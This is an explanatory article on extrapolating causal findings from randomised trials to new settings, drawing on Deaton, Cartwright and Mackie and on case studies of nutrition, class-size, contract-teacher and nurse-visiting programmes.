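# Carrying Causal Findings from the Study Population to a New Setting

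## What does a trial establish, and what does it leave open about other places?

In causal research, extrapolation means using an effect measured in one group or place to infer the effect in another, where nobody has measured it. A hospital extrapolates when it adopts a drug based on trials from other countries, and so does an education ministry when it copies a reading programme from abroad. The people, places or systems in which researchers measured the effect are the study population. The group or place someone wants to draw a conclusion about is the target population, or target setting. The problem arises in medicine, economics, education and psychology, where researchers usually call it external validity.

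Much of the discussion concerns the randomised controlled trial, in which a chance procedure such as a coin toss decides which participants receive a treatment and which go into a control group without it. Journals publish the results of about 140 such trials a day, according to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023). Each result describes the people who took part and may not hold for anyone else. To see why, it helps to look at exactly what a trial measures.

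### The average treatment effect

Suppose a pupil may or may not receive tutoring before an exam. She has two possible scores, one with tutoring and one without, which statisticians call her potential outcomes. The effect of tutoring on her is the difference between them. Nobody can observe that difference, because she cannot both have the tutoring and go without it. But the mean of a set of differences equals the difference between the means, so a researcher who can estimate the mean scores with and without tutoring can estimate the mean effect. This average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between everyone in a given population receiving the treatment and no one receiving it. The same step fails for other statistics. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright note that a researcher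 cannot learn the median effect, or how widely the effects spread, from a trial without adding substantial assumptions.

An equation makes the point more exact. In a slightly simplified version of the one that Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, uses, the outcome of person i is

Y_i = a + b_i X_i + W_i

Here X_i is 1 if person i receives the treatment and 0 if not, a is a baseline, and W_i is the sum of all other causes that add to the outcome independently of the treatment. The effect of the treatment on person i is b_i, which has a subscript because the treatment may help one person a great deal and do nothing for another.

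The mean outcome in the treated group is a, plus the mean of their b_i, plus the mean of their W_i. In the control group X_i is zero, so the b_i drop out and the mean outcome is a plus the mean of W_i there. Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference in means = (mean of b_i among the treated) + (mean of W_i among the treated − mean of W_i among the controls)

The last bracket is error, which might reflect, for example, more strong pupils in the tutored group than in the other. Random allocation makes this error zero on average across all the ways chance could have split the same participants into two groups. It also makes the treated group, on average, typical of all the participants. The difference in means is therefore an unbiased estimate of the mean of the b_i among the people in the trial. The great attraction of the method is that researchers don't have to list or measure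 the other causes.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), a reply to their critics, Deaton and Cartwright compare it to an archer who misses by two feet to the right half the time and two feet to the left the other half. The statistician Stephen Senn objects in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018) that causal inference never required perfect balance between the groups. They disagree less on this than the tone suggests, since Deaton and Cartwright accept that a correct standard error already allows for chance imbalance. They worry more about differences that arise after the allocation, for instance when patients work out which group they are in. An enormous trial without such differences would give the mean of the b_i among its participants almost exactly, but it would still not establish what the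 mean is in other places.

Suppose tutoring adds 5 points for pupils with free afternoons and nothing for pupils with an after-school job. If 80 of every 100 pupils in the trial have free afternoons, the average treatment effect is 4 points, although no pupil gains 4. In a town where only 20 of every 100 pupils have free afternoons, the average effect is 1 point. Both figures are correct, because the average effect depends on the mix of pupils as well as on the tutoring.

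Researchers and officials do forget that a trial's result may not hold elsewhere. The RAND health experiment, a large American trial of insurance plans, found that medical spending fell by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for each one per cent rise in the copayment, the part of the bill that patients pay. Deaton and Cartwright recount that health policy analysts have treated this figure as a universal constant ever since. Aron-Dine and colleagues argued in 2013 that recent studies do not reproduce it and that even the original data may not firmly support it.

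### Internal and external validity

Campbell and Stanley (1963) gave the standard definitions of internal and external validity in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. An experiment without internal validity can't be interpreted, so it provides no finding to extrapolate.

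Their account of what can go wrong is still useful. Internal validity suffers when something other than the treatment changes the outcome and the researcher takes the change for the treatment's effect, as when pupils simply grow older between two tests. External validity suffers from interactions, that is, when the treatment works differently depending on some further condition. Their example is a film against prejudice. Psychologists often give the audience an attitude test beforehand, and a hundred questions about anti-Semitism might alert viewers to a message that they would otherwise have missed while enjoying the love story. The film might then work only on audiences that had taken the test. If everyone in both groups took it, the comparison between the groups is sound and gives no hint of the problem. (The few published studies pointed the other way: pretests had no such effect, or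 weakened the treatment.)

Campbell and Stanley add that, strictly, an experiment demonstrates an effect only under the conditions its participants shared, including the barometric pressure and the orientation of the stars. People who generalise ignore most of these conditions because they assume laws under which the conditions make no difference. These assumptions vary with the subject. Someone who experiments on iron bars can ignore having weighed them first but should record the magnetic field, while someone who experiments on pupils can ignore the magnetic field but should record any earlier measurement. Such guesses come from experience with many experiments, and nobody can deduce them from a single experiment.

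Deaton and Cartwright point out that whether a study's result holds elsewhere depends on facts about the world outside the study, unless the design selects participants who represent the target. The term "external validity" can therefore mislead, since it sounds like a merit of any well-designed study. In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) recommends dropping this framing and starting with a hypothesis about the target, then asking what evidence would establish it. That evidence might include experiments on other populations.

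Cartwright separates three claims that writers on policy tend to conflate: that a treatment worked somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial establishes the first. If the average effect is positive, then at least some participants benefited, though others may have been harmed. The step from this to the wider claims is easy to miss. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, concluded from several of them that cash transfers "can increase school enrolment and attendance". This is logically correct, since a programme that has done something can do it, but Deaton and Cartwright suspect that most readers will take it to mean that cash transfers probably will have this effect in most places.

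Repeating a finding gives less assurance than one might hope that it will hold elsewhere. Bertrand Russell's chicken learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, and she is right every day until he wrings her neck for Christmas dinner. More mornings would not have helped her, because she needed to know why he was feeding her. A treatment that works in general may also fail in a particular case. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears the airway of almost anyone because it relies on bodily structures that nearly all people share, but Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher’s view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, adds that it will fail if disease has swollen the oesophagus too much.

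"For us" may refer to the population from which the participants came or to another population. Suppose researchers draw 1,000 pupils at random from a city's school register and then toss a coin for each to decide who gets tutoring. The random draw makes the pupils' b_i representative of the city's, and the coin toss makes the comparison between the tutored and untutored pupils fair. With both in place, the trial's average is an unbiased estimate of the city's average.

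Most trials assign treatment at random but don't choose their participants at random. The participants are volunteers, or patients at hospitals that agreed to help. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) lists further reasons for unrepresentative samples, including enrichment (deliberately recruiting patients likely to show an effect) and rules that exclude vulnerable groups. Even results from a random sample can be wrong for the population it was drawn from if the treatment affects people outside the trial. Fertiliser may raise the income of cocoa growers in a trial, yet lower growers' income overall once everyone uses it and the price of cocoa falls.

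The random draw does not justify conclusions about a different population. The town with the working pupils, for example, was never on the register. Trial participants also fit many descriptions at once (urban, poor, willing to fill in forms, under fifteen), and random allocation does not identify which ones the effect depends on.

### Moderators, mediators and arrow diagrams

A moderator, or effect modifier, is a variable on which the size or direction of an effect depends, such as the after-school job in the invented example. A support factor is a condition without which the treatment has no effect. An unnoticed moderator makes an unrepresentative sample dangerous. *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) illustrates this with a simulated trial of an employment programme whose effect depends on the education of the participants' parents. When the simulated researcher recruits from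 a single educational group, the estimate holds only for that group. The same sample would have done no harm in that respect if the programme's effect had not depended on parental education.

A mediator lies between cause and effect, and the cause works through it. If tutoring raises scores by getting pupils to practise more, then practice is the mediator. Researchers draw such relations as diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second:

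tutoring → practice → exam score

An after-school job leaves less time for practice, so the drawing has an arrow from the job to practice. The arrows show that practice depends on both tutoring and the job, but not how the two combine. A reader cannot tell from them whether the job makes tutoring useless or only lowers everyone's practice by the same amount.

Now add the ambitions of the parents. If families choose for themselves, ambitious parents both sign their children up for tutoring and push them in other ways, which puts one arrow from ambition into tutoring and another from ambition into the exam score. Ambition is then a confounder, a common cause that makes tutoring look better than it is. Tossing a coin removes the arrow into tutoring, because nothing but the coin now decides who gets it. The arrow from the job into practice stays where it was. Randomisation acts on the causes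 of treatment, and a moderator does its work further along. (The do-operator and the selection diagram, two later additions to these drawings, put the difference into formal terms.)

Knowing the mediator can help carry a finding to a new setting. *Evidence-Based Policy*, Weinberger's (2014) review of a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, discusses a nurse who could tell unusually early that an infant had a certain disease. She believed that she was noticing changes in colour, activity and appetite, which makes these the mediators between the disease and her diagnosis. If she relied mostly on colour, other people who can see the colour change would probably do about as well. Checking this takes more than an ordinary trial. An experimenter who sets the mediator at random learns how it affects the outcome, but also cuts the link from the original cause to the mediator, and so can't measure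 the contribution of the whole path.

### What randomisation secures

Deaton and Cartwright's central argument follows from the equation. Each b_i depends on the circumstances of person i, so the average effect depends on how those circumstances are distributed. Two populations have the same average effect only if the circumstances have the same net influence, on average, in both. But one would expect work, income, health and institutions to differ from place to place, and random allocation in one place does not make them the same in another. The equation itself may also be different in the new setting. For example, cash payments that require parents to take their children to a clinic cannot improve health where there is no functioning clinic.

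They also argue that randomisation loses its advantage once the result is applied elsewhere, which advocates of trials find harder to accept. Randomisation is appealing because it requires so little prior knowledge. To apply the result in a new setting, however, the researcher has to know the moderators, how they are distributed in both populations, and whether the treatment works in the same way in both. That is much of the knowledge that the trial had made unnecessary. They say repeatedly that they are not against trials, only against the belief that rigour in establishing an effect carries over to its use elsewhere.

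Several commentators granted most of this but answered that trials are still generally the best way to estimate an average effect. In *Comments On*, the economist Guido Imbens (2018) credits the spread of randomised experiments as part of a shift that has made empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s, and he fears that the critique will undo some of that progress. The commentators' answer is persuasive where effects vary little. If b_i is nearly the same for everyone, its mean is nearly the same in every population, even if the people differ in other ways. The remaining errors arise within the study, and randomisation protects very well against them when little is known about the other causes. Reiss gives the example of parachutes, whose effect is so large that it far outweighs any differences in the strength of people's bones.

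The assumption that effects vary little is itself a claim about people outside the trial, but the trial's data can count against it. A treatment that adds the same amount to everyone's outcome shifts the distribution without changing its spread, so a clearly different spread in the treated group rules out a constant effect, although an equal spread does not prove one. Researchers can also build variety into the study. Campbell and Stanley single out a 1958 experiment by Page in which teachers rolled a specially marked die to decide which pupils would get brief written comments on their exam papers. The comments improved results on the next exam, and there was almost no sign that the effect varied across the 74 randomly chosen teachers, 12 school systems, six grades and all levels of performance. A head teacher has far better reason to rely on this result than on one from an equally rigorous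 trial in a single classroom.

Researchers disagree about how common such stable effects are. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in the same exchange that the results of medical trials are consistent across settings when compared as relative effects. Deaton and Cartwright found this hard to believe of medicine and said it was certainly false of economics.

In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's view of the status of trials but was puzzled by how they presented the alternatives. In a remark they quote, he distinguishes the confounding of treatments, which trials neutralise, from the differences between populations, which his own methods address. A researcher can know little about the first and a lot about the second. This seems right, and it weakens the objection that the benefit of randomisation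 is lost when a result is applied elsewhere. For example, a doctor may not know why some patients seek out a drug and others avoid it, yet have good records of age and kidney function in both the trial and her own city. The trial deals with the confounding, which she could not have adjusted for herself. She still needs a reason to think that age and kidney function are the moderators that matter. The trial can give her only part of that reason, because it contains no information about how the drug would act without a condition that all its participants shared.

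## What happened when programmes that had worked were tried somewhere else?

Researchers often notice a condition shared by everyone in a study only when someone repeats the programme without it. The standard examples are nutrition counselling for mothers, smaller school classes, teachers on short contracts, and home visits by nurses. Each programme did well in one place and much less well in another. Each failure has an explanation, but some of these explanations are weaker than the usual retellings suggest.

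### Nutrition counselling in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a nutrition programme with World Bank money. Village workers weighed children aged 6 to 36 months every month. Those who were severely underweight, or who had stopped gaining weight properly, got extra food for at least three months. The workers also taught mothers how to feed and care for their children, because the designers believed that poor child care caused most malnutrition. The programme eventually had about 9,000 village centres.

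The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report, India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) counted a child as malnourished if it weighed less than 75 per cent of the reference weight for its age. Over the five to eight years to 1990, the malnourished share of enrolled children fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the group of districts. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, counts the project among the very few anywhere to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period.

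The evidence that educating mothers caused this fall in malnutrition is weak, though philosophers who retell the case often treat the effect as established. The programme was not randomised, and the evaluators had no proper control areas. They compared the programme's districts with nearby districts and with national trends, allowed for rising incomes, and credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this programme and the other nutrition programmes in the same areas. In one survey, malnutrition fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points a year in five programme districts and by 0.3 to 1.1 points in three districts without the programme. These ranges overlap, although the survey also included families outside the programme, which would dilute any effect. Mothers also received counselling as part of a package with feeding, immunisation and deworming, and the evaluation cannot isolate the effect of the counselling.

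Bangladesh copied the design in 1995. The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project cost about $66 million and reached 59 of the country's 480 subdistricts. It aimed to cut severe malnutrition among children under two by 40 per cent and moderate malnutrition by 25 per cent. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report, Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) brings together several studies of its effects. The charity Save the Children found severe malnutrition in 11 per cent of children in project areas and 12 per cent elsewhere, and moderate malnutrition in 35 and 36 per cent. A study for the Bangladeshi government found no difference either. The World Bank's evaluators built a better comparison group from a national survey and found differences at the end of the project of 1.2 percentage points in moderate malnutrition and 0.2 in severe malnutrition.

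Weinberger says the project did so little because it educated mothers, when in Bangladesh the mother-in-law distributes the family's food. Cartwright and Hardie made this explanation well known among philosophers.

The evaluations partly support this. The World Bank's appraisal document for the project mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each. The World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, a longer evaluation published the same year, identifies two missing links in the project's chain of causes. The project neglected men and mothers-in-law, and it tried to raise women's weight during pregnancy, although their weight before pregnancy matters more for the baby. In two conservative subdistricts, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were less likely to bring their children to be weighed.

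But figures in the same evaluation make it hard to put most of the blame on mothers-in-law. Only about 23 per cent of married women in male-headed households lived with one. Two-thirds of the women in these households decided alone what to cook, as did 43 per cent of those who lived with a mother-in-law. Men usually did the shopping, so there is at least as good a case that husbands controlled the food. The evaluators also examined what stopped women from following three recommended practices they knew about. Living with a mother-in-law made a clear difference to only one, exclusive breastfeeding, which has little to do with who shares out the family's meals.

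Lack of money and time mattered more. In project areas 94 per cent of women said they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53 per cent avoided it. Women with farm work could not easily rest, and poor women could not easily eat more. Delivery was also poor. Over two-thirds of the children eligible for extra food did not get it, and more than a third of the mothers whose children did get it said they had never discussed nutrition with a project worker or attended a meeting about it. Workers in Tamil Nadu had 60 days of training before they started, then regular refresher sessions and close supervision. When the evaluators showed growth charts to ten of the Bangladeshi workers, none could pick out the child who was growing adequately.

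In their project assessment, the World Bank evaluators say the approach did less well than in Tamil Nadu mainly because it was poorly implemented, especially in the training of workers, and because mothers lacked resources. They also criticise the project for aiming its counselling too narrowly at women, when husbands and often mothers-in-law share in decisions about health and nutrition. The bank had some warning about the lack of resources, since its own 1985 study of nutrition in Bangladesh had described malnutrition as essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment, and had given nutrition education one paragraph in 54 pages.

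The comparison areas changed as well. Halfway through the project, the World Bank evaluators found a small but statistically significant benefit, which had mostly disappeared by the end. In the meantime, rice harvests had grown and the real price of rice had fallen, so children outside the project were eating better too. The evaluators thought this could plausibly explain the shrinking effect, although declining implementation could as well. They calculated that giving families rice would have saved lives at about half the cost.

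The mother-in-law story therefore fairly describes one of the project's several weaknesses. Nobody compared villages where the project counselled mothers-in-law with villages where it counselled only mothers, so nobody has shown how much this weakness mattered. An official who learned only the philosophers' lesson might have invited mothers-in-law to the sessions without changing the workers' training.

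### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

The Tennessee evidence was much stronger. In 1985 the state began Project STAR, an experiment in 79 schools that eventually involved more than 11,000 pupils in their first four years of school. The experiment randomly assigned pupils and teachers within each school to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils, ordinary classes of 22 to 25, or ordinary classes with a teaching assistant. In *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions* (1999), the economist Alan Krueger found that pupils in small classes gained about four percentile points in their first year and about one more in each later year, while assistants made little difference.

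In 1996, California began paying schools to reduce classes in the first years of primary school from nearly 30 pupils to 20 or fewer, and most schools did so very quickly. CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021), a blog post from a British education think tank, puts the cost at $1 billion a year at first and $1.7 billion later. Schools hired 12,000 extra teachers in the first year, many of whom had not finished their training. To make space for the new classes, schools took over rooms meant for music, art, sport and special-needs teaching.

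Tennessee had faced neither problem. A school could join STAR only if it had enough pupils for at least one class of each type, and enough rooms for those classes. Qualified teachers were also much easier to find for a few extra classes in each of 79 schools than for a whole state at once. Qualified teachers and usable rooms are support factors. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) insists that a policy needs a complete set of support factors in the new place too.

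George Bohrnstedt and Brian Stecher documented the shortage of teachers in their evaluation for the state, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (2002). They report that the share of teachers in these grades without full credentials rose from under 2 per cent to more than 12 per cent in two years. Schools with many poor pupils had the worst shortages, because experienced teachers took the new jobs that opened up in richer districts.

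It is less clear that the policy failed. According to CfEY, achievement fell in many schools, and where it rose, smaller classes had almost nothing to do with it. Bohrnstedt and Stecher were more cautious and called the evidence on achievement inconclusive. Test scores rose across California in these years, but nearly every school had reduced its class sizes at about the same time, and the state was also changing its curriculum and tests. Hardly any similar pupils remained in large classes to serve as a comparison, so the policy may have had an effect that nobody could isolate.

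Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin partly solved this problem in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009). They used changes in class size caused by the policy and by yearly shifts in enrolment to separate the effect of class size from the effect of who was teaching. Smaller classes raised scores in mathematics and reading, but the growing share of teachers who had neither experience nor full certification offset part of the gain, especially in schools with many poor and minority pupils.

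This supports the usual explanation, except that the shortage of qualified teachers reduced the benefit of smaller classes rather than eliminating it. That is what one would expect, since most of California's new classes had a qualified teacher. The evidence about rooms is thinner. Many schools lost rooms, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the shortfall in benefit came from crowding and how much from inexperienced teaching.

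California could have found little warning in the Tennessee data about the effects of hiring teachers who were still in training. Krueger found that teachers' measured characteristics, such as experience and degrees, made little difference to pupils' scores in STAR. But all the teachers in the experiment were qualified, so this finding does not show how pupils would do with a teacher who was only halfway through training.

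### Contract teachers in Kenya

Kenya abolished fees for primary school in 2003, and classes became very large. Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer tested one remedy in western Kenya (*School Governance, Teacher Incentives, and Pupil-Teacher Ratios*, 2015). A charity gave randomly chosen schools the money to hire one extra teacher. Each school's committee chose the teacher, paid them about a quarter of a civil-service salary, and could decline to renew the contract after a year.

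Within these schools, pupils were randomly assigned to move to the new contract teacher or stay with the permanent one. Scores rose among those who moved but did not improve significantly among those who stayed, although the average class had shrunk from 82 pupils to 44. In Tennessee, a smaller cut in class size had worked. Duflo and her colleagues suggest that the contract teachers came to work more reliably, and that some of the permanent teachers worked less once they had help.

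The Kenyan government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country. Before the hiring began, Tessa Bold, Mwangi Kimenyi, Germano Mwabu and colleagues arranged a trial in 192 schools spread over all the provinces, and published the results in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (2018). Some schools got no extra teacher. The others got one on the same kind of contract, but were randomly assigned to have the scheme run by either the charity World Vision or the Ministry of Education.

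Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where the charity ran the programme, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The effect was close to zero where the ministry ran it.

The programme had worked in western Kenya but failed nationally. The remoter provinces, the poorer families and the passage of time are unlikely explanations, because they applied equally to both groups of schools in the trial and the charity still got results. The systematic difference between the groups was who delivered the programme. Without the charity's schools, people could have blamed any of the other factors, as in the other cases.

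It is harder to establish what the ministry did differently. Bold and colleagues found that teachers' measurable characteristics explained little of the gap. The ministry was slower to fill posts and often paid salaries late. The national teachers' union also fought the scheme in court and through strikes, and demanded permanent jobs for the contract teachers. The ministry's teachers therefore had more reason to expect permanent jobs, and less to fear if their contracts were not renewed. These explanations are plausible and fit the data, but the researchers did not randomise late pay or union pressure.

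The size of the government's plan may have been part of the cause. A union has much more reason to fight a ministry over 18,000 teachers than to fight a charity over a few dozen. If so, even a trial that the ministry ran before anyone announced a national scheme could have misled the government.

### Nurse home visiting in the United States and England

The Nurse-Family Partnership sends trained nurses to visit first-time mothers on low incomes, from pregnancy until the child's second birthday. The psychologist David Olds began testing it in the late 1970s with 400 women in and around Elmira, New York. In *Improving the Delivery of Prenatal Care and Outcomes of Pregnancy* (1986), Olds and colleagues report that the youngest visited mothers had babies 395 grams heavier than those of similar mothers without visits, and that smokers who received visits had 75 per cent fewer premature births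 than smokers who did not.

A second trial, with 1,139 women in Memphis, Tennessee, had different results. Harriet Kitzman and colleagues, in *Effect of Prenatal and Infancy Home Visitation by Nurses* (1997), found no effect on birth weight or premature birth. But the visited mothers were less likely to become pregnant again within two years (36 per cent, against 47 per cent of the others), and their children needed less medical care for injuries.

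England adopted the programme in 2007 as the Family Nurse Partnership and later tested it in a trial called Building Blocks. Michael Robling and colleagues describe it in *Effectiveness of a Nurse-Led Intensive Home-Visitation Programme for First-Time Teenage Mothers* (2016). They recruited 1,645 pregnant women aged 19 or younger at 18 sites. Half were offered up to 64 visits on top of the usual services, and the other half had the usual services alone. The trial had four main outcomes:

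| Outcome | With nurse visits | Usual services |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in late pregnancy | 56% | 56% |
| Average birth weight | 3,217 g | 3,198 g |
| Pregnant again within two years | 66% | 66% |
| Child had an emergency visit or hospital admission by age two | 81% | 77% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Robling and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify continuing the programme, though they found small benefits on some secondary measures, such as mothers' reports of their children's language. A follow-up using official records found that the visited children did slightly better in their first year of school, but it found no reduction in abuse or neglect.

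The usual explanation is that English mothers already had good care. All of them had free midwives, family doctors and health visitors (nurses who see every family with a young child), while many of the poor American women in the early trials had much less. A trial compares the programme with whatever people get without it. Suppose that with the programme, 70 of every 100 children in each country get their vaccinations on time. If 50 would have done so without it in the United States and 68 in England, the effect is 20 percentage points in the United States and 2 in England.

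This is a sound point about trials in general, and it probably accounts for some of the difference. But it implies that English mothers without a visiting nurse should have done about as well as American mothers with one, and on repeat pregnancies they did not. In England 66 per cent of mothers, with or without a visiting nurse, were pregnant again within two years, compared with 47 per cent of mothers without visits in Memphis. The English and Memphis mothers differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that usual care in England had left the nurses nothing to improve.

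A Dutch trial raises a similar doubt. The Netherlands also provides care for all mothers and young children, yet Jamila Mejdoubi and colleagues found in *The Effect of VoorZorg* (2015) that child protection agencies had received reports on 11 per cent of visited children by age three, compared with 19 per cent of those not visited. The Dutch programme screened for women with several serious problems, while the English one accepted nearly any teenager pregnant with her first child. Perhaps the visits help mainly the women at highest risk, and the English programme enrolled too few of them. No trial has randomly assigned both the nurse visits and the level of usual care, so both explanations remain possible.

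### Four kinds of difference

Each case has become an example of one way a result can fail to carry over. In the philosophers' account of Bangladesh, the cause did not play the role it needed to, because what a mother knew did not determine what her child ate. In California, at least some schools lacked a condition the programme needed to work. In Kenya, a different organisation delivered the programme, and in England, the programme was compared with a different alternative.

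These labels are less separate than they look. Weinberger points out that whether the first applies depends on how one describes the cause. If the cause is educating mothers, it has no role in a household where someone else controls the food. If it is educating whoever controls the food, the same cause works in both countries, and the programme in Bangladesh failed to supply it. A programme can also have several of these problems at once. In Bangladesh, the counselling missed some of the people who made decisions, many mothers lacked the money to act on it, the workers had less training than those in Tamil Nadu, and cheaper rice was improving children's diets in the comparison areas.

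Only the Kenyan researchers tested their explanation by experiment. They suspected that the implementer mattered, so they varied the implementer and kept the rest of the programme as constant as they could. Researchers could have done the same in Bangladesh by inviting mothers-in-law in half of the villages, or in California by randomly assigning experienced teachers to some of the new small classes. In the other three cases, the explanation came after the disappointing result, when almost any difference between the two places could be used to explain it.

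## What must be in place for a cause to work in a new setting?

Since 2012, Nancy Cartwright and several co-authors have been developing a method for working out what a programme depends on before officials adopt it. The method builds on an account of causes that the philosopher J. L. Mackie published in the 1960s.

### From a house fire to support factors

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asks what investigators can mean when they conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove would have started one too. They also know that it was not sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire with nothing flammable nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot.

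Mackie's answer is that the short circuit belonged to a combination of conditions. Together, the short circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were enough for a fire, and without the short circuit the rest would not have been. The whole combination was not necessary, because fires start in other ways. Mackie named such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Let S be the short circuit, C the other conditions in its combination, and O all the other combinations that would start a fire. Then

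fire if and only if (S and C) or O

where neither S nor C is enough alone.

In everyday talk people mention S and leave out C. Weinberger notes that only practical interest separates the two, so a fire inspector could just as well blame the missing sprinkler. What people leave out also depends on the set of cases they are comparing, which Mackie calls the causal field. Someone who asks what causes influenza may have all human beings in mind, or only people already exposed to the virus. If they mean only exposed people, exposure can't be the answer, because everyone in the group was exposed. Similarly, the Tennessee class-size experiment could not reveal the need for qualified teachers, because all the classes had them.

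A fire either starts or doesn't, but exam scores and birth weights vary by degree and have many causes at once. Cartwright therefore asks only that the combination be enough to produce a contribution to the outcome. The other members of the combination are the cause's support factors. They determine b_i in her equation, the effect of the treatment on person i, which is zero for a pupil who lacks a necessary support factor.

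### Three premises

Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie used this idea in their book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) to set out what an official has to establish before concluding that a policy will work. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013), a commentary on the book, quotes their argument in full. In slightly simpler words, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The policy works there, meaning that it was one of the causes of the outcome in the study population.
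2. The causal principle that connected the policy to the outcome there also holds here.
3. The support factors that the policy needs are present here for at least some people.
4. Therefore the policy works here, for at least some people.

A causal principle is a reliable connection between a cause and an effect, such as the one in Cartwright's equation. These connections depend on the underlying structure. Cartwright remarks that even three toasters on sale in Oxford, all designed for the same job, have different structures inside. An official therefore needs evidence to assume that two school systems or two villages work alike.

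A good trial supports only the premise that the policy worked in the study setting. The other two premises need evidence about the target, and Cartwright and Hardie specify that they must hold after the policy has started, because a policy can change the conditions it relies on. California, for example, had few unqualified teachers until it created thousands of new classes. An official who checks for support factors beforehand may therefore find some that the policy will use up. Chicago School economists made a similar argument against government intervention in general. They argued that once a government acts on a regularity in people's behaviour, people adjust their habits and the regularity disappears.

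Weinberger uses a pack of cards to show that evidence for one premise need not be evidence for the conclusion, contrary to another of Cartwright and Hardie's claims. Learning that a card is red makes it more likely to be the queen of hearts, which is a queen, but a red card is no more likely to be a queen than a black one. Similarly, a successful trial elsewhere need not, on its own, make success here more likely. This objection does not defeat the three-premise argument, but the argument needs support for all its premises together.

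### From some people to an average

The conclusion that a policy works for at least some people is weak, because the average effect depends on how many people benefit. Suppose a reading programme adds 10 points to the score of every child who has a complete set of support factors, and nothing to the scores of other children. If 60 of every 100 children have a complete set in the study population but only 10 in the target, the average effect falls from 6 points to 1, even though all three premises are true.

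Weinberger points out that the average could even be negative. In one of Cartwright and Hardie's examples, a quiet place to study at home helps a child who wants to do homework but lets another child text friends out of the family's sight. Suppose that in the target, 30 of every 100 children also lose 5 points because of the reading programme. The gains total 100 points and the losses 150, so the average effect is a loss of half a point, though the programme still "works here" in Cartwright and Hardie's sense.

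Cartwright argues that the average effects in the study and the target will match only by accident unless every combination of support factors is equally common in both. Checking each factor separately is not enough. Suppose a child benefits only if she has both a quiet room and an adult who listens to her read. In the study, half the children have both and the other half have neither, so half of them benefit. In the target, half have only a quiet room and the other half have only a listening adult, so none benefit. A survey that counted rooms and adults separately would show no difference between the two places.

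This is one reason Cartwright dislikes the common official advice to look for programmes that have succeeded in trials in similar settings. The US Department of Education gave schools this advice without specifying in what respects the settings should be similar to their own. Researchers on Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave public housing, tried to be more specific by warning that their results applied only to families with similar homes, surroundings and reasons for moving. Cartwright objects that they seem to have listed whatever came to mind, and asks why they left out where the cities were.

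She also complains that the advice is wasteful. The mix of people in the study was not the best possible, so there is no reason to aim for it. If 90 of every 100 children in the target lack only a quiet room, the ministry could open the school library in the evenings. If that gave all of them what they needed, the average effect would be 10 points, more than the study found. An official who knows the support factors, and not only the average effect, can therefore sometimes improve on the original result.

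### Two searches

Cartwright and Hardie recommend two searches to find out whether the premises hold. In a horizontal search, the official lists the support factors that helped the policy work in the study and checks whether the target has them. In a vertical search, she moves between more concrete and more abstract descriptions of the cause, looking for one that is true in both places.

Security cameras in car parks show why she needs both. Hardie and Cartwright (2012) point out in *Evidence alone is not enough* that if cameras reduce theft by frightening thieves away, the council should make them easy to see. If they work by helping the police catch thieves in the act, the council should hide them, and there must be enough police officers nearby to make an arrest. It may also matter whether courts accept the recordings, which is irrelevant if the cameras only deter. "Cameras reduce theft"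 is too vague to produce a list of support factors, so the official must first decide how the cameras work.

A more abstract description usually holds in more places. In Cartwright's example, borrowed from geometry, a body moving on a sphere with no force acting on it follows a great circle, which is also the shortest path between two points. On a flat surface it still follows the shortest path, but there are no great circles. The official then has to work out what the abstract description amounts to locally. *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues, 2020) suggests that programme designers write the general version and local staff fill in the details. For example, a designer might specify that cash payments must cost families little to collect. In North Macedonia, cheques that people could cash at local banks and post offices met this requirement,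 but other countries might need something else.

The same action can also fit two abstract descriptions with opposite effects. British social workers sometimes press fathers to attend parenting classes. This may give a child's carers better information, which should help the child. But in some communities, Cartwright suggests, it may also publicly humiliate the father, which can make him aggressive, including towards the child. Good results among fathers who do not feel humiliated would not show what happens among those who do.

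Weinberger's main objection to the vertical search is that Cartwright and Hardie say little about which abstraction to choose. "Educate whoever controls the food" and "educate whoever supervises the child" may fit Tamil Nadu equally well, yet they could refer to different people in Bangladesh. Knowing that the programme worked in Tamil Nadu is not enough to choose between them. The choice is a causal claim that needs its own evidence, for instance from households in Tamil Nadu where one woman controlled the food and another looked after the child.

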